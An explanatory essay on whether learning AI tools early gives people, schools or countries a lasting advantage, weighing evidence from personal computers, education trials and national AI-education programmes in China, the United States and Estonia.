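# Does early exposure to a new technology give a lasting advantage? The evidence from computers and what it means for AI

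## The question and what would count as an answer

Many parents, schools, employers and governments believe that people who start using artificial intelligence (AI) early will stay ahead of people who start later. AI here mostly means chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer typed or spoken requests with text, computer code or pictures. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so even its first users have had only four years with it. Personal computers offer better long-run evidence, because people held much the same belief about them in the 1980s, and the children of that decade are now middle-aged.

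In *The AI hesitation gap*, Bryant (2026) reported that 46% of American adults felt pressure to learn or use AI tools in their jobs, though the figure comes from edX, which sells online courses. In *AI is remaking the workforce faster than universities can decide how*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described employers who expect graduates to know AI and professors who ban it. President Trump's executive order *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (White House, 2025) made "early exposure to AI concepts and technology" federal policy. The United Arab Emirates is bringing AI into the curriculum from kindergarten, while Norway has nearly banned it in elementary schools. Critics in Norway argue that the delay could leave pupils less prepared, according to the World Economic Forum's *Which skills will help people most in an AI-driven future?* (2026).

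Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, found that some parents let their teenagers use AI but would prefer that no student used it. When the researchers asked why, the most common kind of answer, given by about a fifth of these parents, was that children who don't use AI fall behind.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Start now or fall behind" combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that early users benefit now, as when a student with a chatbot finishes an essay sooner than a student without one. The second is that early users learn something that makes them better at the work when late starters begin. The size of the gap at that point is the head start. The third is that the head start persists and still shows in earnings, education or performance years after the late starters began. Only a head start that persists in this way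 is a lasting advantage.

Early use of a technology can bring benefits without giving a lasting advantage. Suppose a chatbot saves an office clerk an hour a day and takes no skill to use. A colleague who starts two years later saves the same hour from his first day. The clerk has had two years of saved hours, which may be valuable, but once he starts, she has no advantage over him.

Writers on AI often don't separate early gains from lasting ones. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that "those who move first and adapt sooner gain more", and also predicts that competition and falling costs will spread the benefits to a widening share of society. If they do, the early movers' advantage may be temporary. Surveys of AI use don't establish a lasting advantage either. In the World Economic Forum's *The next AI divide is between learning and earning* (2026), the head of the youth company Goodwall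 and a co-author from HP reported that 91% of the young people in Goodwall's survey used AI at least weekly. They conceded that it was much less clear whether this had changed their economic prospects.

### How a head start could last

Practice could make further learning faster. People get better at most things through use, which economists call learning by doing. If a year with one chatbot makes the next tool quicker to master, the early user's lead keeps growing even after the late starter begins. This depends on transfer, which is whether a skill learned on one tool or task carries over to another. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a mathematical model of companies deciding when to adopt AI, includes a version of this mechanism. In the model, a company that runs small trials builds its own know-how, while a company that commits early to a full system risks owning an outdated one. Under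 some conditions, the best course is to experiment now and commit later. This result describes a hypothetical company, and it holds only if know-how from the trial still applies when the better system arrives.

Early exposure could also give a lasting advantage through scarcity. Employers pay extra for a skill while few people have it, and a worker who gets that extra pay early may carry it into every later salary negotiation. Hale (2026), in *'That is the wrong model for the AI era'*, reported that most employers would pay a premium for AI skills and that employers now expect basic AI skills from all workers. The premium cannot last for basic skills, because employers have no reason to pay more for them once every applicant has them.

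Early interest may also steer people into a field. A twelve-year-old who enjoys playing with a chatbot might choose computing at sixteen and study it until twenty-two. The White House had something like this in mind when it claimed, without citing evidence, that early exposure "sparks curiosity and creativity". The advantage comes from the later years of study, so it could last even if everything the child learned about the first tool were out of date.

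Early exposure may also change how a firm or school works. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. Where employers did nothing about chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one on the job. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and trained their staff, 93% had. Chatbot users in workplaces with such initiatives were also more likely to report entirely new tasks (17% against 8%). Keener employers may have keener staff, so the initiatives may not explain the whole difference. Reorganised work can outlast any one person's skill, but it belongs to the workplace, so a late starter who takes a job there can benefit within weeks.

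### How it could vanish

Late starters can catch up because they begin with better tools and teaching and avoid some of the early users' mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) offers a hint of this among companies. It compares firms that recruited AI staff in 2016 or 2017 with a late group that did not. The gain from combining AI capability with "AI readiness", roughly how suitable conditions were for using the technology, was statistically clear only in the late group. However, firms chose when to recruit, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

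The tool can also become easier to use. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, attributes the rapid spread of AI partly to ease of use in its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), since people can type or speak to it without special training. The less skill a tool requires, the less an early user can know that a newcomer doesn't. The report also says that 40% of American employees use AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, so experience with AI is becoming less scarce. Experience with personal computers stayed scarce for much longer. The first mass-market model appeared in 1981, and computers took another twenty years to reach most American homes.

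An early advantage can also disappear because the skill itself becomes useless. Economists call this skill obsolescence, when a skill loses market value because technology or demand has changed. Tool skills, meaning knowledge of how to operate a particular product or version, are the most exposed. The share of a head start left after ten years can be calculated from the yearly rate of loss. Obsolescence leaves early users worse off than catching up does. If late starters catch up, everyone still has a useful skill, but if the skill becomes obsolete, early users have spent hours learning something that no longer has market value, while late starters spent those hours on something else.

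### Why early users are a misleading sample

Comparing the later earnings of people who started early with those of people who did not can easily give the wrong answer about whether starting early helped. Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026), a survey of 3,000 American pupils in grades 7 to 12, found the most frequent and varied AI use among those in private schools and those with college-educated parents. Suppose a researcher in 2040 finds that the heavy users of 2025 earn more than their classmates. Their schools and families would probably have led to higher earnings even without chatbots. Selection bias is the error of crediting a technology with differences that already existed between people who adopted it and those who did not.

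The same has happened among adults. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, matched a survey of 18,000 Danish workers to government records and found that ChatGPT users earned slightly more than others in the same occupation before ChatGPT existed. Years of schooling and school grades did not predict who used it, so adjusting for them would not have removed the bias. Among listed companies, those that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, had median revenue of about $2.3 billion in 2024, against $210 million for the rest, according to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026).

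### The test that would settle it

A randomised trial chooses by lot which pupils get the technology early, so rich and poor, keen and indifferent pupils end up in both groups in similar proportions. Researchers can then attribute later differences to the technology. The ideal trial for AI would introduce it to half of a large set of schools when pupils are eleven and to the other half when they are fifteen, then compare the pupils at thirty. Chatbots have not existed long enough for anyone to finish such a trial.

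The long wait matters because early effects tend to shrink. Kraft (2020), an education researcher, gives the example of high-performing charter schools in Boston, which are publicly funded but independently run and admit pupils by lottery. Studies of the lotteries found large effects on test scores, moderate effects on going to college and limited effects on finishing it. A study that measured only test scores would have badly overstated the lasting gain.

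Trials of AI face a further difficulty because the comparison group will use it too. Parents in Bursztyn and colleagues' main experiments reported that 92.7% of their teenagers had already come across AI tools. A school trial now compares more AI with less, or earlier teaching with later, and Kraft advises expecting smaller effects whenever the comparison group has access to something similar.

### Reading the size of an effect

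Education researchers usually report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. The effect size is the average score of the group with the technology minus the average of the group without it, divided by the standard deviation. If pupils with laptops average 510 on a test, pupils without them average 500, and the standard deviation is 100, the effect size is 0.10.

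That is ordinary for education, though it sounds tiny. In the 1960s the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, based on a few laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates. Kraft reviewed 747 randomised trials in schools, found a median effect of 0.10, and suggested calling anything below 0.05 small and anything from 0.20 up large. The Center for Global Development's *How Big Are the Impacts of International Education Interventions?* found the same median in poorer countries. Kraft cites a tutoring programme with an effect of 0.23, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 59th.

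The choice of test matters as much as the size of the effect. Kraft notes that tests closely matched to the lesson often show effects two to four times as large as broad state exams do. Pupils who spend a term practising with a chatbot will probably do well on a test of chatbot use, but their mathematics may be no better.

### "No effect" and "no effect detected"

A trial can fail to find an effect because the technology does nothing, or because the trial was too imprecise to detect what it does. By convention, researchers call a result "not significant" when chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than 5% of the time. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) warned against treating such results as proof of no effect.

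The confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, helps to tell the two cases apart. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviewed 141 trials with 1.2 million pupils. The average effect was 0.06, which gives a random pupil from the programme a 51.7% chance of outscoring a random pupil from outside it, according to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*. The intervals were 0.30 wide on average. An interval of that width centred on 0.06 runs from −0.09 to 0.21, from modest harm to a gain Kraft would call large, so such a trial can't show whether the programme worked or failed.

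Humlum and Vestergaard's 2026 study of Danish workers is an example of a precise null result. They compared how the earnings of chatbot users and non-users changed after ChatGPT arrived, which cancels out any fixed gap between the groups. The difference was about zero, and the confidence interval excluded average effects larger than 2% two years after the launch. But Kraft cites an estimate that raising a pupil's achievement by 0.20 standard deviations, a large gain, adds about 2% to yearly earnings, so the Danish data may not rule out an effect on pay as big as that. Two years is also far too short to test whether an advantage lasts.

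### Whose advantage?

The advantage could go to a child, a worker, a firm, a school system or a country, and evidence about one does not settle the question for the others.

Much of what a child gains from early exposure may be an advantage over other children. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 993 American parents what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager. The amount rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. The researchers also told about half the parents that pupils with unrestricted use of a chatbot had later scored nearly 20% lower on a reasoning test without it. Those parents came to think that AI damages reasoning, but they offered just as much money as the others, even though 57% of them wanted no student to use AI at all, compared with 44% of the others. About half of the people recruited failed a comprehension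 question and dropped out, so the sample overrepresents careful readers, but fear of a child being outranked explains the pattern better than belief in AI's benefits. If every child gets the subscription, none of them moves up the ranking, so one early starter's success is weak evidence of what would happen if a school system taught everyone early.

Workers and firms can split a gain in any proportion. Among the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they used the time they saved for other job tasks. An employer can then get more work from them without paying them more, which is why Humlum and Vestergaard measured workers and workplaces separately. They found no effect on earnings or hours in either.

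The White House order links pupils' early lessons to national leadership in AI, but that connection needs separate evidence. A country could lead in AI with a few thousand researchers and a great deal of capital. It could also grow rich from AI even if people who started lessons at six earned no more than those who started at sixteen.

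## The case for starting early

People who urge an early start with AI all expect late starters to lose out, but they disagree about what early users gain. In *Import AI 397* (January 2025), an issue of his newsletter, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that getting useful work from an AI system used to take careful thought, technical set-up and complicated instructions. Now he could talk to Claude bluntly and in shorthand, as he would to a patient colleague. Because Claude could write the code and explain unfamiliar subjects, he was limited mainly by his own imagination. He concluded that people would compete more on curiosity and boldness than on technical skill with the tools, and that the winners would be those who had "exercised a whole bunch of curiosity" with AI systems. Because curiosity is unevenly spread, he feared "inequality on steroids", with a small group getting a vast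 amount done while everyone else watched.

Brando Miranda, a Stanford researcher who uses AI to help produce computer-checked proofs, put more weight on speed. In *Embrace AI or Be Left Behind* (April 2026), Miranda argued that the threat to researchers comes from other people who use AI, who will explore more ideas and catch more errors, "and that gap compounds". Miranda described AI as a force of nature and wrote that "the only rational response is to learn to work with it". But this argument compares people who use AI with people who refuse it. Someone who starts late is still a user, so the argument supports using AI now better than it supports having started years ago.

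Advocates of AI lessons in early childhood make a stronger claim about timing. *China's kindergarten coders*, a 2025 opinion piece in eSchool News, compares AI with language: a child who starts French at four may grow up without an accent, unlike an adult who starts at thirty. It quotes Weipeng Yang, a researcher in early childhood education, who expects children who start young to develop "intuitive fluency" and to understand how AI thinks. Liz Ngonzi, the founder of a social impact institute, says in the same piece that pupils fall a year behind for every month they are not on board. Taken literally, that would put a pupil who waited one school year about nine years behind. The piece cites no study that compares children who began AI at four with children who began at twelve. The analogy also has a weak point, because a chatbot answers in the language the child already speaks. A fair test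 would give four-year-olds and twelve-year-olds the same lessons and compare the groups at the same later age.

### The argument step by step

These writers share an argument, though none of them sets out every step. It begins with the claim that skill with AI is tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully write it down, as with riding a bicycle. There is good reason to believe this. In a March 2023 remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the newly released GPT-4 could do, and that people would discover it together over the coming years. If a model's makers can't list its abilities, nobody can write a complete manual, and users have to learn by doing. To test the claim, researchers could give one group a good written guide and another group the same number of hours of free use, then set both the same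 unfamiliar tasks. If the guide works just as well, a late starter can catch up by reading it.

Much of what users learn through practice is where models fail. A chatbot may summarise a long contract correctly and then misquote one clause in the same confident tone, and someone who has relied on such a misquotation learns which answers to check. Researchers could also test this by showing experienced and new users the same answers, some with planted errors, and counting how many errors each group catches. It is harder to tell whether the knowledge stays useful when a new model arrives. If the new model stops misquoting contracts, the experienced user knows about a fault that no longer exists. An advocate of starting early can reply that the habit of checking carries over even when the particular faults do not, which would make it a general skill rather than one specific to the tool.

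The next step in the argument, that practice compounds, matters most for a lasting advantage. Suppose two people each start at a skill level of 1, but one starts two years earlier. If skill grows by 20% a year, the early user has reached 1.44 when the late starter begins. Ten years later, their levels are about 8.9 and 6.2. The early user is still 44% ahead, and the gap has widened from 0.44 to 2.7. If practice instead adds a fixed 0.2 each year, the early user stays 0.4 ahead, so a lead of 40% shrinks to 13% after ten years. If skill levels off after a year or two of practice, the lead disappears. People who say that the gap compounds are assuming the first pattern, but the other two are just as easy to imagine.

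Advocates have reason to expect the first pattern, because each new model may reward habits that users already have, such as splitting a job into parts, giving the model the right background and checking what comes back. Users can also keep a list of ideas that last year's model couldn't handle and try them as soon as a better one appears. Researchers could test this by following people through several releases and giving long-time users and newcomers the same tasks each time. If the compounding argument is right, the long-time users' lead will hold or grow with each release. If it shrinks, their skill is not transferring. Advantages other than skill can also build up. A researcher who publishes more papers this year may get a better post next year, which may bring better students and more money.

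Early users may also take on harder work. Once AI does the routine parts, they can try projects that were previously beyond them and learn the subject as they go. Miranda thinks the skills that remain for people are choosing the right problem, framing the question and designing a process that catches errors. These skills could stay useful after any particular product is replaced. Selection bias makes the effect of early use hard to establish, even with Anthropic's data on experienced Claude users, because ambitious people choose harder tasks with or without AI. A randomised trial that recorded the difficulty of the tasks people chose would avoid this problem. For a child, the equivalent would be an early taste of computing that leads to years of studying it. Research on high-school computer science courses in Maryland helps to test whether this happens.

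The last step extends the argument from individuals to groups. If the earlier steps hold, whole classes, regions or countries without access will fall behind. Governments care most about this step, but it takes the longest to test, because researchers would have to compare places that introduced the technology at different times and wait for the pupils to grow up.

### Compulsory lessons in China

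In November 2024, China's Ministry of Education set the goal of making AI education "basically universal" in primary and secondary schools by 2030 (*Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education*, 2024). Pupils are to experience AI technologies in the first years of primary school, from about age six, understand and apply them in later primary and junior high school, and create projects in senior high school. The ministry said it wanted to build "a talent reserve" for technology-led growth and find young people with the potential to innovate.

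Zou (2025) reported in *Beijing makes AI education compulsory in public schools* that Beijing was the first provincial-level region to make comprehensive AI education compulsory. Since autumn 2025, each school has had to provide at least eight class hours a year, either as separate lessons or within subjects such as science. Yang Cheng (2025) reported in China Daily's *Beijing semester kicks off with a scientific focus* that the requirement covers more than 1,400 schools and about 1.83 million pupils. A pupil who received the minimum in all twelve grades would have 96 class hours, or fewer than one a month. That may be enough to explain what AI is and how to use it sensibly, but it provides little of the regular practice on which the compounding argument depends, so pupils would still have to get most of their practice elsewhere.

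By April 2026 the head of Beijing's education commission was saying that every pupil took at least eight hours of AI classes a year, according to the State Council of China. National rules were looser: the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued with four other government bodies, calls for AI courses in sufficient quantity but leaves the number of class hours to local authorities. Man reports in *The silicon blackboard* that in May the authorities released a four-volume handbook, with one volume for each stage from lower primary to senior secondary. Man also cites a figure of 87.7% for AI adoption across Beijing's schools by the end of 2025, but that figure does not measure whether pupils learned anything useful.

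### The American order

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on AI education covering kindergarten to twelfth grade, roughly ages five to eighteen. In a fact sheet published the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025), the White House said the order was meant to foster interest and expertise in AI "from an early age" to keep America dominant in the field. The order sets no teaching hours and does not require any school to teach AI, so the AI teaching a child gets depends on the state, district and school.

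The order gave deadlines to federal agencies instead. It created a task force under the president's science office and gave it 90 days to plan a national AI contest for pupils and teachers, which agencies then had to hold within a year, by about July 2026. The order also told the task force to seek partnerships with AI companies and universities to produce stand-alone online lessons, and told the Education Department to favour AI in its grants for teacher training. The Labor Department had to encourage apprenticeships and courses that lead to AI credentials. These measures make AI lessons easier to offer, but they could leave one district with a full course and its neighbour with none.

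### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia planned to give every upper secondary school the same AI tools at once. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025) promised free AI applications from September 2025 for 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 (aged about 16 to 18) and training for their teachers. The programme is named after Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the 1990s. President Alar Karis credited Tiger Leap with starting the country's digital state, but did not compare Estonia with a similar country that had waited. The education minister, Kristina Kallas, linked the new programme to Estonia's economic competitiveness. Linnar Viik, who helped found both programmes, said the advantage would go to people who used AI "the smartest", not to those who used it most.

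AI Leap hardly counts as early exposure for these pupils. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, cites a study that found that 90% of upper secondary pupils had already used AI for learning by early 2024. Ten months later, 47% of teachers had still never used it in their work. AI Leap mainly offers guidance to pupils who already use AI, along with an application that behaves differently from an ordinary chatbot. If a pupil requests an essay on Greek gods, the application first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time.

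Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes a slower first year than the announcement had promised. Schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons until December 2025, so pupils got access only in late January 2026. All 154 upper secondary schools and about 4,900 teachers took part. By March, 7,700 pupils had activated accounts and just under half of them used the application each week, fewer than one in five of the pupils who could have used it. According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report from November, 182 pupils gave it a lukewarm average rating of 3.07 out of 5.

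In the 2026/27 school year AI Leap is expanding to vocational schools and to basic schools, which teach children up to about sixteen. The programme is training basic-school teachers before giving their pupils the application, Õpetajate Leht reported in *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, which helped to build the application. In its November report, OpenAI gave no results on learning. It cautioned that accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advised governments to commission independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto.

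### The fairness argument

If early familiarity with AI gives a lasting advantage, children from more advantaged families, who already use AI most in Britebound's survey, will gain it at home, and the rest will gain it at school or not at all. If schools wait for proof and the advantage turns out to be real, the poorest pupils will have missed years of practice that richer pupils had. If schools start early and familiarity turns out not to matter, pupils will have lost only a few lessons. This is a serious argument even for someone who thinks a lasting advantage unlikely, provided that the lessons are few and don't replace teaching in reading or mathematics.

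China's education ministry acts partly on this reasoning. Its 2024 notice told local authorities to narrow the gap between town and country by sharing courses online, moving AI teachers to rural schools and pairing rural schools with urban ones. Yi Dai, an education researcher in Macao whom Man interviewed, likens the national plan to the literacy campaigns of the twentieth century. In *A Strong and Safe Start with AI* (2025), OpenAI wants teenagers to have "broad access" to AI at home and at school, though it sells the product they would use.

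Clark pointed out that anyone with an internet connection can already talk to a knowledgeable and patient AI teacher, so the inequality he feared comes from differences in curiosity. A school that only gave every pupil an account would leave those differences unchanged. The designers of AI Leap similarly feared that pupils with good study habits would use chatbots to push ahead, while weaker pupils would let the chatbot think for them. In a survey of 5,000 Europeans aged 13 to 19, which OpenAI cites in its November report, 79% had used AI for homework or assignments but only 47% had received guidance on how to do so. This version of the fairness argument depends only on some pupils using AI badly now and teachers being able to help them use it better, whether or not early use gives a lasting advantage.

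Schools may not manage that equally well. Between February and April 2026, a participant in AI Leap's student programme interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five upper secondary schools, and described the visits in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026). The participant was most surprised by how much the schools differed, in a programme meant to give them all the same start. At some schools, people did not know how to create an account.

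## The case for waiting and the case for general knowledge

Terence Eden (2026), a programmer who used to work for the British government, opened his post *I'm OK being left behind, thanks!* with an old conversation in which someone urged him to buy cryptocurrency because it was the future of money. Eden replied that he would rather wait until it was more useful, less volatile, easier to use and completely reliable. When the other person asked whether he wanted to get left behind, Eden wondered, "What is there to be left behind from?" He reasoned that if Bitcoin was going to free everyone from drudgery, it would free the latecomers too.

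He takes the same view of AI. In parts of the post quoted in a thread on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, and republished by frontpage, Eden says he has tried a number of AI tools and found few of them useful yet. He also ignored Git, the program most programmers now use to track changes to their code, when it first came out, and learned it once it was stable and employers had begun to ask for it. If AI is as good as people say, he expects to become productive with it "on a timescale of my choosing not yours".

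This assumes that a good tool is also an easy one. Git partly supports this assumption. One programmer in the thread had moved a large project to Git only the year before, about twenty years after its release. Some of his colleagues had never used it at work until then, and they had kept their jobs. But some useful tools never become easy. The violin has been a mature technology for centuries, and it still can't be learned in a week.

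Cryptocurrency is also a misleading comparison, because people who bought bitcoin early and sold at a high price made their money from those who bought later. Someone who learns a tool early owns nothing that later learners have to buy. If early users of AI have a lasting advantage, it must come from what they know or what they have done with AI.

### Lessons that expire

Uwe Friedrichsen, who writes about software, argues in *You are not left behind* that most of what early users know goes out of date. He remembers DOS, the operating system that most personal computers ran before Windows. Many DOS programs had to fit into 640 kilobytes of memory, so people learned tricks for freeing up space to start larger programs. Database programmers similarly learned to add hints to their queries, because the database would otherwise choose a slow way of finding the data. Then Windows took over managing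 memory, databases became better at choosing, and people who arrived later never needed the tricks.

Friedrichsen sees the same pattern in prompt engineering, which means wording requests so that an AI model gives useful answers. Two years before he wrote, companies were offering very high salaries for this skill, and an industry had formed to teach it. He now considers that knowledge basically obsolete, and he expects most of what people learn about today's tools to be worthless in about a year.

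The one-year figure is a guess, and he chose examples of knowledge that expired. In his database example, the hints went out of date, but programmers still write queries in SQL, as they did in 1995. How long early learning lasts therefore depends heavily on which part of a technology a person learns.

Early learning could even do harm. One commenter in the frontpage thread, who uses AI for coding every day, suggested that people who wait might do better because they won't be stuck with a way of working that goes out of date in six months. Psychologists call it negative transfer when an old habit gets in the way of a new task. The commenter gave no evidence that this happens with AI, but if it does, it would put early users behind instead of ahead.

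### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a tool takes 40 hours to learn today and will take 10 hours in two years, once its makers have removed the quirks. Suppose also that nothing people learn about it now will be useful by then. An early user spends 40 hours now and another 10 on the later version, while a late starter spends only 10. The early user spends 40 more hours learning but has the tool for an extra 104 weeks, so starting early is worthwhile if it saves her more than about 23 minutes a week. An accountant who would save an hour a day should start now, even though what she learns will be useless in two years.

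Even if everything she learns carries over, the late starter catches up after spending the 10 hours that she can skip. Her head start can never be larger than the time a newcomer needs to reach her level, so first users can keep less of an advantage as a tool becomes easier to learn. Practice can compound past this limit only if skill with AI has no ceiling.

Pupils have less to gain from using AI now than workers do, because the purpose of schoolwork is practice. An accountant wants the finished accounts, but a teacher sets an essay so that the pupil will practise writing, and a chatbot that cuts the work from two hours to twenty minutes also cuts the practice. Pupils also have better uses for the time, such as reading and mathematics. How much this matters depends on the size of the programme. Beijing's minimum of eight class hours a year takes very little time from other subjects, while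 a daily lesson would take a lot.

### What waiting can miss

Friedrichsen thinks ignoring AI would be a mistake. In the early 1990s he knew developers who were convinced Windows would never succeed on the PC. Windows was then unstable and unpleasant to program for, so staying with DOS looked safe, and for a while it was. But the developers stopped following Windows, and by the time DOS was clearly finished, they had to start almost from scratch against competitors with years of experience. He thinks they could have adopted Windows late without harm if they had kept watching it and noticed when their customers began to move.

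In software development, he thinks it is already time to add AI, partly because AI companies have pushed so hard to create demand. He can't say whether or when AI will become the main way of writing software. He advises people to learn enough to follow its development and to accept that some of that knowledge will go out of date.

Eden learned Git when employers began to ask for it, and by the same rule some people may have reason to start now. Canva, the design software company, now assesses how well job candidates work with AI, according to Conffab's *The future belongs to people who can just do things*, a summary of a conference talk. Two people in a Hacker News thread could both follow Eden's rule and reach opposite decisions, since one asked which jobs did not require these tools by now and the other said elsewhere in the thread that he and most of his team still worked without them.

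*Fear is not advocacy*, a programmer's blog post, recommends joining the "late majority", the people who adopt a technology after about half of its eventual users have. Latecomers meet fewer bugs and learn as much of the new practice as they need while their industry changes. That is good advice for someone with a secure job and colleagues to learn from, but a graduate looking for a first job has neither.

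People who wait also have to guess what kind of technology they are waiting for. In a 2026 post on Seth's Blog, *In its larval state*, the marketing author Seth Godin recalled that he wrote an article about the future of email marketing some thirty years ago and that most of its readers did nothing about it. He asked whether AI is more like the web and email or more like virtual reality headsets. Godin's examples of early scepticism are technologies that succeeded, while Eden starts from one that he thinks had little to offer him. Neither choice of examples shows which kind AI is. For someone who doesn't know, trying the tools for a few hours each year is an easy way to find out.

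### No known success among school systems

Justin Reich, who studies the history of education technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has looked for lasting advantages among school systems that adopted new digital technologies quickly. He wrote in *What past education technology failures can teach us about the future* in October 2025 that he had never come across a country, state or municipality where quick adoption brought students durable benefits. The first districts to encourage pupils to bring mobile phones to class, he wrote, prepared them for the future no better than more cautious districts did. He also saw no sign of faster growth, better education or happier citizens in the countries that put their classrooms online first.

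Reich reports that he knows of no success. He did not compare early and late adopters matched for wealth and school quality and find a difference close to zero, so Altman and Bland's warning about absence of evidence applies. The weight of his claim depends on how likely he would be to hear of a success if one existed. He would probably hear of a large one, because ministries and technology companies have good reason to publicise it, but he could easily miss a small one. If early internet access had raised a country's test scores by 0.05 standard deviations, nobody would have noticed without a careful comparison.

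Estonia, with its Tiger Leap programme, is the obvious place to look for a counterexample. But it would be hard to compare Estonia fairly with a country that waited, because countries that connect their schools early probably also differ from others in wealth and government.

Reich also has an explanation for why speed should not help. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's podcast episode *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All* (2026), he said that teachers first use a new technology to do what they already did, as when they moved the same notes from the chalkboard to the whiteboard and then to the projector. Better teaching comes later, if at all, after teachers, principals and families have worked out new routines. He expects useful improvements to take ten or twenty years. A school system that moves first also has to teach before anyone knows what works, as American schools did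 when they spent nearly two decades on ineffective lessons in checking websites.

Reich found the same uncertainty at Google DeepMind, a leading AI company. On a visit to its London office, he asked every engineer he could find whether they knew how to train a junior engineer to write code with an AI assistant. None said yes. He asked what a seventh-grade computer science teacher was supposed to do if Google didn't know.

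However, schools can't wait the way Eden can. Reich calls AI an "arrival technology" because it turns up in classrooms whether or not anyone has chosen it. In Edutopia's *Justin Reich on Making Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School*, he pointed out that middle schoolers never brought smart boards to class themselves. A school that wanted smart boards formed a committee, tried some products and bought one. A school can put off lessons about AI, but its pupils will go on using chatbots for homework. Reich advises schools to run their own careful experiments.

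### Knowledge that outlasts the tool

People who put general knowledge first agree with Friedrichsen that tricks go out of date, but they don't think schools should simply wait. They want schools to spend the time teaching what will still be useful whichever tools survive, such as reading, mathematics, subject knowledge and some understanding of how computers work.

Simon Peyton Jones, a computer scientist who helped create the programming language Haskell, has made this case for computing. He chairs Computing at School, the group behind much of England's 2014 reform of computing lessons. In the GOTO interview *How to Discover the Binary System as a Child*, he said that English schools used to treat computing as a vocational subject, which pupils took because it taught useful skills. His group wanted every child to learn it as a foundation, like mathematics or biology, including children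 who would never work with computers.

In July 2023 Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, said that AI would "blow that future away" for children learning to code. Peyton Jones (2023), in *Why we must (still) teach our children to code*, replied that schools teach many things that machines do better. A cheap calculator multiplies instantly, yet primary schools spend hundreds of hours on arithmetic, because people who can't handle numbers earn less and have worse health. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people with poor numeracy often had a harder start in life, which may explain part of the gap in pay and health. But it does show that a machine's ability to do a task doesn't settle whether children should learn it.

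His main argument is that understanding a machine gives people some control over it. To someone who has never written a program, a computer is a magic box, and they may follow it when it gives bad advice. Writing even simple programs shows a child that the machine is carrying out instructions one after another. A chatbot is also a program, which predicts the next piece of text by multiplying and adding a very large number of stored values. Peyton Jones joked that a chatbot writing your CV would confidently say that you had won the Nobel prize twice. A pupil who knows that the program produces likely text would find this less surprising, and would be less inclined to trust an answer just because it sounds fluent.

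Peyton Jones also predicted that programmers would be in more demand than ever, partly because a language model was very unlikely to write a 100,000-line program any time soon. AI has improved at programming much faster than he expected. But he said his argument about schools would hold even if AI could write perfect programs, because he wants children to become citizens who can make informed judgements about technology. The lessons could be worth having for that reason even if they never raised anyone's earnings, and so gave no lasting advantage in the sense used here.

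On the Ryan Institute on Complexity podcast, Reich described two possible stories about AI. In the first, working with AI is hard to learn, so pupils should start as soon as possible under a teacher's supervision. In the second, getting text out of a chatbot is easy, and good users are the ones who can judge the result. If you ask ChatGPT about plumbing, Reich said, you need to know about plumbing to tell whether the answer is good, and knowing about AI won't help. If the second story is right, schools can prepare pupils for AI largely by teaching the subjects they already teach. Neither Reich nor his host, Jess Love, thought science could yet show which story was correct.

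The same reasoning makes early use of AI risky for beginners. Love explained that senior engineers can check and correct the code an AI assistant writes. Junior engineers may miss its faults, and may never learn to spot them if they rely on the assistant. A pupil who starts early could then end up with more experience of chatbots but less ability to judge what they produce.

Andreas Schleicher, who heads education work at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made a similar choice more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. In Hackaday's *Expert Says Don't Teach Kids to Code* (2019), he preferred data science or computational thinking, which means breaking a problem into steps a computer could carry out, to "a very specific technique of today". The Hackaday writer largely agreed that concepts last longer than any one programming language, but objected that pupils have to practise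 them in a current language such as JavaScript or Python.

### Why knowledge may need practice

Peyton Jones accepts much of that objection. He calls the choice between knowledge and skills a false one, because people rarely understand an idea deeply until they have used it many times. He also warns that learning to think logically about programs may not help people think logically about other things. This is a serious limit on the general-knowledge view. Almost every job uses reading and arithmetic, but a more abstract ability may be useful only in the subject where a person learned it.

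Friedrichsen's story about the DOS developers is also awkward for this view. They knew a lot about programming in general, but that did not save them when their customers moved to Windows. One man's memory of a few colleagues can't show how common this was, but it shows how general knowledge could fail. General knowledge may make a new tool quicker to learn without removing the need to learn it, and a competitor who has already learned it will still be ahead for a time.

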